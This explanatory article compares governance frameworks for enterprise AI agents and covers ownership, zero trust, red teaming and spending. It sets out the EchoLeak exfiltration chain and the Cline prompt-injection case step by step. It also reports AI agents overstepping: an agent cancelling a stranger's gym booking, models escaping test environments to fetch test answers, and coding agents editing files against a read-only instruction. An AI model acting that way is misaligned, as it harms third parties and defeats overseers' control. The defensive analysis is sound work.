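# Risk-based governance of AI agents in companies: ownership, zero trust, continuous red teaming and security spending

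## AI agents in a company and how they cause incidents

Risk-based governance of AI agents means deciding how much access and freedom to give AI software according to the harm it could do, and making particular people answerable for that decision. Companies used to use generative AI mainly to produce text and pictures, and employees decided what to do with them. Many now connect the same models to email, payment systems, customer records and code repositories, and let them act there. Since late 2025, governments, standards bodies, industry groups and AI laboratories have responded by publishing governance frameworks, which are sets of roles, rules and controls that organisations can adopt to manage these risks.

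### What an agent is made of

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human intervention. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), lists the parts of an agent. A large language model, a model trained on text, interprets the situation and picks the next action. It is connected to tools, such as a program that sends email or issues a payment, and to outside data sources, a memory of earlier steps, and a planning routine that turns a goal into a sequence of tasks. The agent also holds permissions, the access rights under which its tools run.

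One of the guidance's examples is an agent that handles procurement approvals and correspondence with suppliers. If a supplier emails a new quotation, the email triggers the agent. The model reads the quotation, looks up the contract in the company's repository, compares the prices, approves the purchase in the finance system and replies to the supplier. A chatbot running on the same model would only draft the reply, and an employee would decide whether to send it.

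Ordinary automation also acts without waiting for a person. For decades, many companies have used scripts that pay every invoice under $500 with a matching purchase order. But a programmer wrote each step of such a script, and the same invoice always produces the same result. An agent receives a loosely specified goal and works out the steps as it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context shifts. It also warns that some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. So a tester cannot list in advance everything an agent might do, which is roughly possible for the invoice script.

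The newest broad figures on how many companies run agents come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% reported that their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These are respondents' reports about their employers, and the sample leans towards senior staff. Of those who described their own use of AI at work, 654 held C-level posts and 195 were individual contributors.

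Surveys of executives tend to give high estimates of AI use. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found in June 2026 that 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology. It contrasts such results with a survey of senior executives that put the share of British firms at 71%. The ONS does not count agents separately. The McKinsey figures are therefore better evidence that large companies are ahead and moving quickly than of the exact share of companies using agents.

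### An attacker steers the agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and any email the agent has just fetched as a single text, and any part of that text can act as an instruction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers can block by enforcing a strict format on whatever users type. Natural language has no such format to enforce. Specialists call an attack through planted content "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from typing instructions straight into the prompt. The indirect kind matters more to a company because the attacker doesn't need an account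 there, only a way to put text in front of the agent.

A closely related problem is the confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its wide access on behalf of a person who lacks that access. The trick doesn't have to involve anything hidden. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee doesn't have permission to do.

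Attackers have used both patterns together. According to the firm Grith, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), someone opened an issue (a public problem report) in the code repository of Cline, an AI coding assistant, on 28 January 2026. The issue's title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package from another repository. After exploiting several further flaws, the attacker got the malicious package into an official Cline update. Grith called this the supply-chain equivalent of a confused deputy, because developers had authorised Cline to act for them and Cline passed that authority to software they had never seen.

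EchoLeak, a better-documented case, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works across Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack on it in January 2025. As Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it, the attacker sends an employee an email worded like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions in it, and writes the most sensitive details available to it into the web address of a picture in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed external links from answers, but it missed links written in a notation that separates the address from the link text.

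The picture then loads on the employee's screen without a click. The one remaining barrier was a policy that blocked pictures from unapproved domains. The attack bypassed it by routing the request through an approved Microsoft Teams address, which fetched the attacker's address containing the stolen data. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

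Copilot could not send email on its own, but displaying a picture sent the data out. Listing the assistant's tools would not have revealed this path.

Researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it against a real victim. They reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. The American cybersecurity agency CISA's entry in the official record, carried by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), reads "Exploitation: none". Microsoft also says that no attacker reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. A small doubt remains, because Microsoft has an interest in saying this and an attack that leaves its victim with a broken image is easy to miss. Accounts that call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit,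 as Reddy and Gujral do in their title, mean that it worked on a product in general use.

The programmer Simon Willison had already seen simpler versions of the attack in a dozen products. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) traces them all to the same combination: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The procurement agent needs all three to do its job, because it reads contracts, receives mail from suppliers, and replies to them.

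### An attacker takes over the agent's access

An attacker can also steal an agent's credentials, the secret keys or tokens that identify it to other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that thieves can take these when companies keep them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. Whoever holds the token can do what the agent can do. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop them, because their requests don't pass through the model.

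An attacker can also gain access less directly, as in the guidance's procurement agent scenario. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents start acting on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow that has little access of its own, and through the agent can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The agent is also a confused deputy, because carefully worded requests get it to do things an ordinary user could not. The audit log records every action under the name of a trusted agent, so the log looks normal and the company is slow to notice.

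The scenario is hypothetical and clearly designed to contain as many mistakes as possible. It is useful because each mistake is ordinary. Companies do grant broad access to get a project moving, and they assess a minor tool by what it can access directly.

The standard remedy for the first of those habits is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its task requires. The procurement agent needs to read contracts but probably not to change them. It needs to approve payments, but perhaps only to suppliers already on file and below some limit. These restrictions would have reduced the agent's blast radius, the most harm it could do with its access, though they would not have stopped the attacker from compromising the tool. An agent's blast radius depends on its permissions and hardly at all on how well its model behaves, so a company can estimate it before an incident.

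### The agent pursues its task in an unintended way

Some incidents happen without an attacker. An agent may satisfy the wording of its goal in a way its user would have rejected, a failure that researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, a procurement agent scored on how fast it clears approvals might split a large purchase into several that each fall below the review threshold.

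In Australia in 2026, a man whom the press called Andrew used OpenClaw, an assistant that can operate websites and other online services, to book his morning gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent got round the gym's booking limits and secured classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check that the person cancelling a reservation had made it. The agent tried cancelling the place of the member at the head of the queue, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to put the other member back, but it could not.

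Information Age reports that Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to do so. If the first account is correct, the agent responded to a question about what was possible by taking an irreversible action against a stranger. In a statement of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as specification gaming and noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

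The story came out in August, but the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the event to 30 April. It identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer ones. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse this sort of thing. The story warrants some caution because it seems to rest largely on Andrew's own account, and he works for a company that sells AI products. But the mechanism is credible, since missing authorisation checks are a common fault in web software. The harm fell on a business whose systems someone else's agent had reached.

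AI laboratories reported similar behaviour in the same weeks, on a larger scale. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several cases. In one, two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to fetch the answers to a test. In another, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, looked up solutions through an internet connection that its testers had left open by mistake. Containment can therefore fail even when specialists build it. But these cases happened during tests, some of them of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do the same.

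### Risk, controls and incident rates

Risk combines the likelihood of an incident with its impact, so a company would misjudge it by relying on either a severity score or an exploitation forecast alone. The GCVE record for the EchoLeak flaw contains both. Microsoft scores the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database scores it at 7.5, but these scores don't measure the likelihood of exploitation. An automated forecast from November 2026 puts the chance of exploitation in the following month at about 7%, even though Microsoft had closed the flaw eighteen months before.

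A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to make an incident less likely or less harmful. For the procurement agent, a filter on incoming mail reduces the likelihood of an incident, and a cap on payments reduces its impact. Neither removes the risk entirely. The risk that remains after a company has applied its controls is called residual risk, and someone has to accept it or switch the agent off.

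One way to judge whether controls work is to compare incident rates. An incident rate is the share of organisations, or of agents, with at least one incident in a stated period, and the two figures can differ widely. If a hundred companies each run fifty agents and one agent in each company causes an incident during the year, the rate is 100% by organisation and 2% by agent. The rate also does not reflect severity, so a misdirected email counts as much as a stolen payment run.

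Companies can try to reduce the likelihood and impact of agent incidents through four elements of governance. Ownership gives a named person, the risk owner, the authority to accept an agent's residual risk and makes that person accountable for the outcome. Zero trust checks each access request and grants no access based on network location or past approval. Continuous red teaming means carrying out authorized attacks on the company's own agents and repeating them whenever the model, tools or permissions change. Spending priorities rank possible controls by how much expected loss each would prevent relative to its cost.

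## The main governance frameworks compared

No law requires companies to follow the main frameworks for governing AI agents, but a customer can make one a condition of a contract. Government agencies wrote several of them as advice. ISO wrote one that auditors can check a company against, and industry groups, a research firm and an AI laboratory wrote others. The frameworks share much of their vocabulary but differ on how much a company should let an agent do, probably partly because their issuers have different interests.

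### Singapore's IMDA framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, issued its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It published version 1.5 on 20 May and a further update on 5 June. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

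IMDA divides its advice into four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risk. The company considers what the agent can do, whether anyone could reverse its actions and how much it decides alone, then limits its tools and access. The second is human accountability. The company divides responsibilities among its own staff and its vendors, and picks the points at which a person must approve an action. It also audits those approvals, because people tend to trust a capable system too readily.

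The remaining dimensions cover technical controls and the people who use the agent. IMDA recommends testing an agent before deployment for accuracy, compliance with company policy and correct tool use, then releasing it gradually and monitoring it. Users should know what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they remain responsible for. IMDA also wants employees to keep the skills that the agent replaces. For the procurement agent described earlier, that would mean making sure buyers can still judge a supplier's quotation themselves.

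More than 60 companies gave feedback on the first version. Version 1.5 now covers risks that arise when many agents interact. It also adds a process for managing changes, because a small change to a complex system can have large effects. The new case studies come from companies including Google, Tencent, Workday and the bank OCBC, and IMDA wrote one on OpenClaw, the assistant in the gym booking case.

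IMDA presents good risk management as a way for organisations to adopt agents "with greater confidence", which fits its job of promoting the industry. Some of the contributing companies sell agents or the models behind them. Their case studies are useful evidence that a company can put a control into practice, but weak evidence that the control prevents incidents, because companies choose which projects to describe.

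### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It is for government, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It covers organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, but imposes no legal duties on them.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, as in the procurement scenario. Behaviour risks include specification gaming and deception.

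A customer support scenario illustrates the design category. A company adds an outside scheduling component to its support agent and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions stored at startup, so it can make sensitive account changes that should require a fresh check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

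Structural risks come from the connections between agents. In the agencies' example, a small coordination flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. No single component has to fail badly for this to happen, so a company that reviewed each agent separately could miss it.

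After describing the risks, the guidance sets out best practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and an appendix lists the basic security measures a company should have before it starts. Overall, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether another solution, such as dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk.

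IMDA's advice is more permissive. Among other arrangements, it describes an agent that works alone and needs a person's approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A procurement agent with a payment cap could fit that arrangement, but its work would be hard to call low-risk and non-sensitive. Security agencies have reason to be cautious because they deal with the consequences of a breach and gain little when a company saves time on purchasing. A company could reasonably start from the security agencies' advice and require a written justification for going beyond it.

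### What NIST has finished and what it has promised

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, doesn't regulate companies, but many voluntarily adopt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use. Its newest documents use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to do so. An "SI agent" in these documents is an AI agent.

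Much of NIST's work specifically on company agents is unfinished. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is a programme of work and has no controls for a company to apply. Paktiti's *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its three pillars as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. Paktiti wrote it for WorkOS, which sells software for managing logins and access.

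The work on agent identity has progressed furthest in public. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 February, describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper is mainly a list of questions about how companies use agents, what new problems agents bring compared with other software, and how a company should identify, authorise and audit them. Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned.

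NIST staff have meanwhile published advice in blog posts. *Back to the Future* (NIST, August 2026) draws on the comments and warns against sharing credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under an employee's own account, and relying too heavily on human approval. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The posts carry less authority than a NIST standard, but for now they are the closest thing to NIST advice on identity written specifically for agents.

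NIST's planned control overlays would be more directly usable. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that whoever writes an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents might, for example, specify how often a company must review an agent's permissions. An auditor who already checks compliance with SP 800-53 could then check agents the same way.

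NIST has not published its control overlays for AI agents. It proposed the overlay project in August 2025 and renamed it from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases. The only overlay text available is an annotated outline from January 2026 on predictive AI, such as software that screens loan applications.

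The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk, the Cybersecurity Framework, to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, so agents are only part of its subject. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held its second workshop on the profile on 14 January 2026.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to prove it may use a service. The guidelines are not specific to AI agents, but agents rely on these tokens. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a finished report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report records the participants' views and lists an update to NIST's incident response guidelines as future work.

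A company will therefore not find finished NIST controls for its own office agents in the overlays or the identity project. It can apply the general controls now and check the overlays when they are published. Waiting would be a mistake, because most of the habits NIST criticises in its August post are old security problems with known remedies.

### The October guidance on rogue agents

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece published by TechRadar on 3 December, Ariel Parnes (2026) criticises a NIST "playbook" for leaving victims exposed. The playbook is almost certainly *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October. Its subject matches the headline of Townsend's article, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026), which covered the document's ten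 practices that month.

The document followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

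The three agencies set out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the preparation stage, developers should give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and send the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also build a way to stop the agent quickly and assume that agents will often find and exploit any misconfiguration, a more pessimistic view than most companies take of their own software.

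The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A company running a procurement agent could adopt the technical controls with little change, but much of the other guidance is written for a laboratory with its own test environments.

The agencies' definition of an incident is also too narrow for a company's own incident log, because it would leave out some of the attacks the company most needs to count. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. They count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The definition would therefore exclude an attack like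 EchoLeak, in which a planted email steered Microsoft's assistant, and the planted instruction in the Cline case.

Parnes has a point about the intended readers, since the practices are addressed to the organisations running the agents and not to those the agents might harm. But the document doesn't ignore victims, as one practice is to coordinate with affected parties and another includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The practices are voluntary, however, so an organisation that an escaped agent has hacked can't use them to compel the developer to cooperate.

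NIST's interests are mixed. It describes its identity work as a way to speed up the adoption of agents, while its partners on the October document, the National Security Agency and CISA, have security missions.

### ISO and the industry frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023, before most companies had agents. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. Adoption is voluntary, but auditors can certify that an organisation meets the requirements. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess its AI risks, choose how to treat them and have designated managers accept the residual risk. ISO sells the text and other firms sell the audits, so both benefit when customers demand certificates. A certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing AI, but the company could follow that process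 and still approve an agent with far too much access.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list describes ten kinds of attack or failure for people who build and defend agents, and suggests remedies for each. The first is goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. Others include misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and poisoned memory. Volunteers wrote the list, many from companies that sell security products. It is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked a type of attack, but it does not assign responsibility within the company for acting on it.

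The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the Agentic Trust Framework in February 2026. The framework applies zero trust to agents under five headings: identity, behaviour, data, segmentation (which limits where an agent can go) and incident response. An agent starts with little freedom and gets more by passing set checks. The framework's author, Josh Woodruff, runs an AI consultancy, and the association sells training and certificates and has security vendors among its members.

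Forrester, a research firm, introduced the AEGIS framework in August 2025 for heads of security. It has six domains: governance and compliance, identity and access, data security, application security, threat management, and zero trust architecture. Forrester sells research and advice to the same executives, so it benefits if the framework leads to further consultation.

Anthropic, which published *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, sells both models and agents. It has direct knowledge of how its models fail, which most other issuers lack. It also has a commercial reason to present the risk as manageable with the right controls, because customers who conclude otherwise will buy less. The CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership group for chief information security officers (CISOs), has a toolkit that CISOs wrote for their peers. They have experience defending budgets before boards, but they also gain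 when boards spend more on security.

Given these interests, it is unsurprising that many industry frameworks recommend more controls and few identify any that a company could drop, but the interests don't make the advice wrong.

### How the frameworks treat the four elements

The table compares seven of the frameworks and guidance documents. "Required" means an organisation must implement the element to conform, and "recommended" means the issuer advises it. "Mentioned" means the subject comes up without a specific instruction on that element.

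| Framework | Ownership | Zero trust | Continuous red teaming | Spending priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA, version 1.5 | Recommended: divide responsibilities within the company and with vendors | Recommended: limit tools and access, manage agent identities | Recommended: test before deployment, then keep testing and monitoring | Absent |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Mentioned: accountability is one of five risk categories | Recommended: strict least privilege, no broad access | Recommended: develop robust evaluations made for agents | Mentioned: consider lower-risk alternatives to an agent |
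| NIST, August identity post | Recommended: bind each agent's identity to the user or system operating it | Recommended: separate identities, short-lived and narrow credentials | Absent | Absent |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October practices | Recommended: involve executives in decisions to pause or restart | Recommended: least privilege, approved connections, monitored gateway | Recommended: attack the controls before deploying them | Absent |
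| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required: assign roles, have managers accept residual risk | Absent | Mentioned: test and review systems, with no call for attacks | Mentioned: provide the resources needed, with no ranking |
| OWASP Top 10 | Absent | Recommended: permissions limited by task and time | Recommended: periodic attack tests for goal hijacking | Absent |
| Agentic Trust Framework | Recommended: record who owns each agent | Recommended: verify identity and limit where the agent can go | Recommended: security checks before granting more freedom | Mentioned: business value is one check |

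"Required" appears only in the ISO row because only ISO wrote its text for certification. That entry applies to ownership, which an auditor can verify from an organisation chart and a signed form. The ISO standard does not specify access controls to limit the damage an agent could do, so a company could meet the standard and still need the other frameworks for most of its technical decisions.

Zero trust gets the most consistent support. Six of the seven frameworks recommend at least some of its controls, and the advice is often concrete enough to implement. In its August post, NIST names existing protocols for issuing credentials to software, limiting what those credentials permit and preventing thieves from using stolen tokens. Engineers developed these protocols for ordinary software over many years, so guidance on agents can refer to them. AEGIS also has one domain for identity and another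 for zero trust.

The frameworks still cover topics other than identity. IMDA gives about six pages to an agent's limits and permissions, eight to responsibilities and human oversight, and eight to testing and monitoring. The imbalance toward identity is clearest in the US work, which is specifically about identity.

Testing also has wide support, but few of the frameworks recommend the repeated attacks that make red teaming continuous. IMDA comes close, with testing that continues after deployment. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. They also advise using AI systems as attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

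The frameworks barely cover spending. Four rows are marked "absent", and the three mentions don't help a company decide which control to buy first. NIST's general guidance on business risk comes slightly closer. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft from October, recommends feeding registers of technology risks into a company's overall risk profile, partly so that senior leaders give technology risk appropriate oversight and resources. That would help an agent's risk compete with other risks for funding, though the draft isn't specifically about agents.

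There is a good reason for this gap. An identity control works in much the same way at any company, so a government agency can recommend it to everyone. But the control's value depends on how likely an incident is at a particular company and what that incident would cost. The agency doesn't know either figure, and most companies have only rough guesses.

The issuers also support their recommendations with evidence that is weaker than outcome data. IMDA relies on current best practices and company case studies, and the Five Eyes agencies illustrate their risks with invented scenarios. NIST points out that the theft and misuse of long-lived tokens has been the root cause of many serious incidents. This is a sound argument for replacing such tokens, but NIST doesn't estimate how much replacing them would reduce the incident rate.

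The October practices have the closest connection to real agent incidents. According to Johnson, cybersecurity experts said that the laboratories' test environments had neither strong technical controls nor outside monitoring to keep models from tools and privileges they shouldn't have. This makes it plausible that the missing controls contributed to the escapes. Estimating how much they would have helped also requires knowing how many environments with these controls still had escapes, and how many without them had no escapes. None of the grounds described here includes that comparison.

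### What companies asked NIST for in March 2026

NIST consulted on agents twice in early 2026, through the identity paper and through a broader request for information on securing agent systems, which drew responses in March. Both raised the question of whether companies can govern agents with their existing security frameworks.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to online services, answered the broader request. Its members include technology companies, banks, security vendors and independent researchers. In its filing, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that users and agents expect fine-grained decisions about access, but the systems that make those decisions are still maturing. On this view, the problem lies partly in how companies deploy these systems. For example, a company's identity system may be able to limit an agent to one supplier's contracts,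 but the company may have set it up only to distinguish employees from outsiders.

Two industry coalitions focused on accountability in their comments to NIST. According to Kotz's summary in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they asked for durable logs, clear attribution of each action, and records that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. That distinction would matter in the gym booking case, where published accounts differ on what the user asked for.

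In a May article, the identity verification company Persona (2026) took a harder line, arguing that existing security foundations "were designed for a world without agents". It gave the example of multi-factor authentication, which requires several proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone. A person can legitimately give all of these to an agent, and may then be unable to see what it does with them. Persona's proposed remedy includes verified human identity, which it sells, but the example is valid regardless.

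Government agencies have mostly favored the existing frameworks. In an August post, NIST calls today's identity standards the foundation for future agent protocols. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to handle agents within their established security frameworks because they consider AI systems to be fundamentally IT systems. But the same agencies concede that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people doesn't always apply to agents.

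One gap in the existing standards is delegation between agents. A procurement agent might ask a second agent to check a supplier, and the second might call a third to search a database. Each should receive only the authority its task requires. WorkOS notes that NIST treats such chains as an open question. NIST's August post mentions specifications that would pass these limits from one agent to the next, but they are still in development.

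Several readers who commented on NIST's post raised a more basic objection, that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does once it gets there. Some were promoting their own products, but the objection is correct. Suppose the procurement agent has its own identity, a short-lived token and permission to approve purchases under $10,000. If it splits a $30,000 order into four, each approval passes every identity check. With existing standards, a company can establish which agent made the purchases and on whose behalf, and can cap the size of each one, but it needs a further control to detect that the four orders are parts of a single purchase.

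## Rating an agent's risk and setting its autonomy

A risk-based framework scales the controls on an agent with what the agent could do, while a baseline approach applies one list of controls to all of a company's agents. A baseline is simpler to run and audit, and some controls, such as logging, add so little burden that a company can require them everywhere. But agents differ widely. Controls strict enough for an agent that pays suppliers would restrict one that summarises meetings too heavily, and loosening them to suit the meeting agent would leave the payments exposed.

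The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on what they can do, what data they see and how closely people supervise them. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review. Those in the middle get an AI impact assessment, and those at the top go to the company's enterprise architects and may need testing. MSD is building software that checks an agent's actions as it runs, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

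Other frameworks scale controls to the company. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) sets three tiers of controls based on an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance. The tiers may help a security team plan its work, but the team still needs a way to tell dangerous agents from harmless ones.

A company can separately adjust two settings that affect what an agent could do. IMDA calls them action-space, the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to act without a person. A coding agent that can change any file but needs approval for each change has a large action-space and little autonomy. In interim advice issued in August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the Five Eyes agencies, told organisations that before choosing controls they should decide how much autonomy an agent needs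 and how much risk they will accept, the technology news site DIGIT reports.

### IMDA's impact and likelihood factors

IMDA points out that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent does. For tasks that do suit an agent, it lists five factors that affect the impact of a risk and five that affect its likelihood.

Impact depends on how much error the task tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data or reach outside systems, how many kinds of changes it can make, and whether anyone can reverse them. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it can't reliably recall an email it sent to a supplier. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task and surrounding system. It also rises if the agent takes in outside material, which exposes it to prompt injection, or if another company runs the agent and the deployer can see little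 of how it works.

IMDA recommends threat modelling and taint tracing to make the assessment more rigorous. Threat modelling means writing out the specific steps an attacker might take. Taint tracing means following untrusted data through every workflow to see where it can end up.

The factors have no weights, so each company has to decide how to combine them. Dayos, which sells automation software, did this for its own IT helpdesk before an agent started working there. It scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It put about 60% of requests, such as password resets, in a tier that the agent handles without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining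 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

Dayos rates each type of request, so it can give one agent different amounts of autonomy for different work. This seems better than a single rating for the whole agent. But Dayos also puts access requests in its lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. Withdrawing access that an engineer gave to the wrong person doesn't remove the files that person has already copied.

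### Four questions from Anthropic's deputy CISO

In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, describes a shorter method that the company's own security reviewers use.

The reviewers begin with the untrusted content the agent takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or web pages. They then list the actions the agent can take and on whose behalf it takes them. To estimate the blast radius, they multiply scope (such as one file or the whole organisation) by severity (such as an annoyance or a serious incident). Lastly, they check observability, including whether the company's security logs distinguish the agent's actions from its user's.

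Reviewers use the answers to grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task, not to calculate a score. By default, they then release the agent to a small group, watch the logs and expand access from there.

An agent can pursue its task in a way nobody wanted even without an attacker, as in the gym booking case. Clinton therefore overstates his answer to the first question when he writes that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the agent-specific risk is "near zero" and the company should move quickly. His claim is roughly right for prompt injection.

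### Promotion through levels of autonomy

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) makes an agent's autonomy depend on its record. An agent starts as an Intern, which can only read and report. A Junior agent recommends actions and carries them out once a person approves. A Senior agent acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal agent runs its own domain and refers only unusual cases to people.

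An agent must pass five gates to move up: performance, security validation, business value, a clean incident record and sign-off by the people responsible. It has to spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. Promotion to Senior requires accuracy above 95%, and promotion to Principal above 99%.

An agent can also be demoted. In RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), a critical incident returns an agent at any level to Intern, and three minor incidents in an evaluation period lower it by one level. RuleMesh, which sells compliance software for agents, also reports that in March 2026 it gave three coding agents what it intended as a read-only evaluation of an application, and two of them edited the source files. A company that wants to limit an agent to the Intern level therefore has to withhold write access,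 since the agent may not follow an instruction to leave files unchanged.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives no evidence for its thresholds, and some are weaker than they look. One is eight weeks without a critical incident. An agent that causes critical incidents at random, at an average of one a year, has about an 86% chance of meeting it, so most agents that a company would want to catch would pass. A clean record is also little evidence that an agent can withstand attacks if nobody attacked it during those weeks.

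For a Junior agent, the 95% threshold measures how often people accept its recommendations, but IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may mean reviewers are approving without looking. An agent could therefore reach 95% because its recommendations are good or because reviewers aren't checking them. A company could find out which by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

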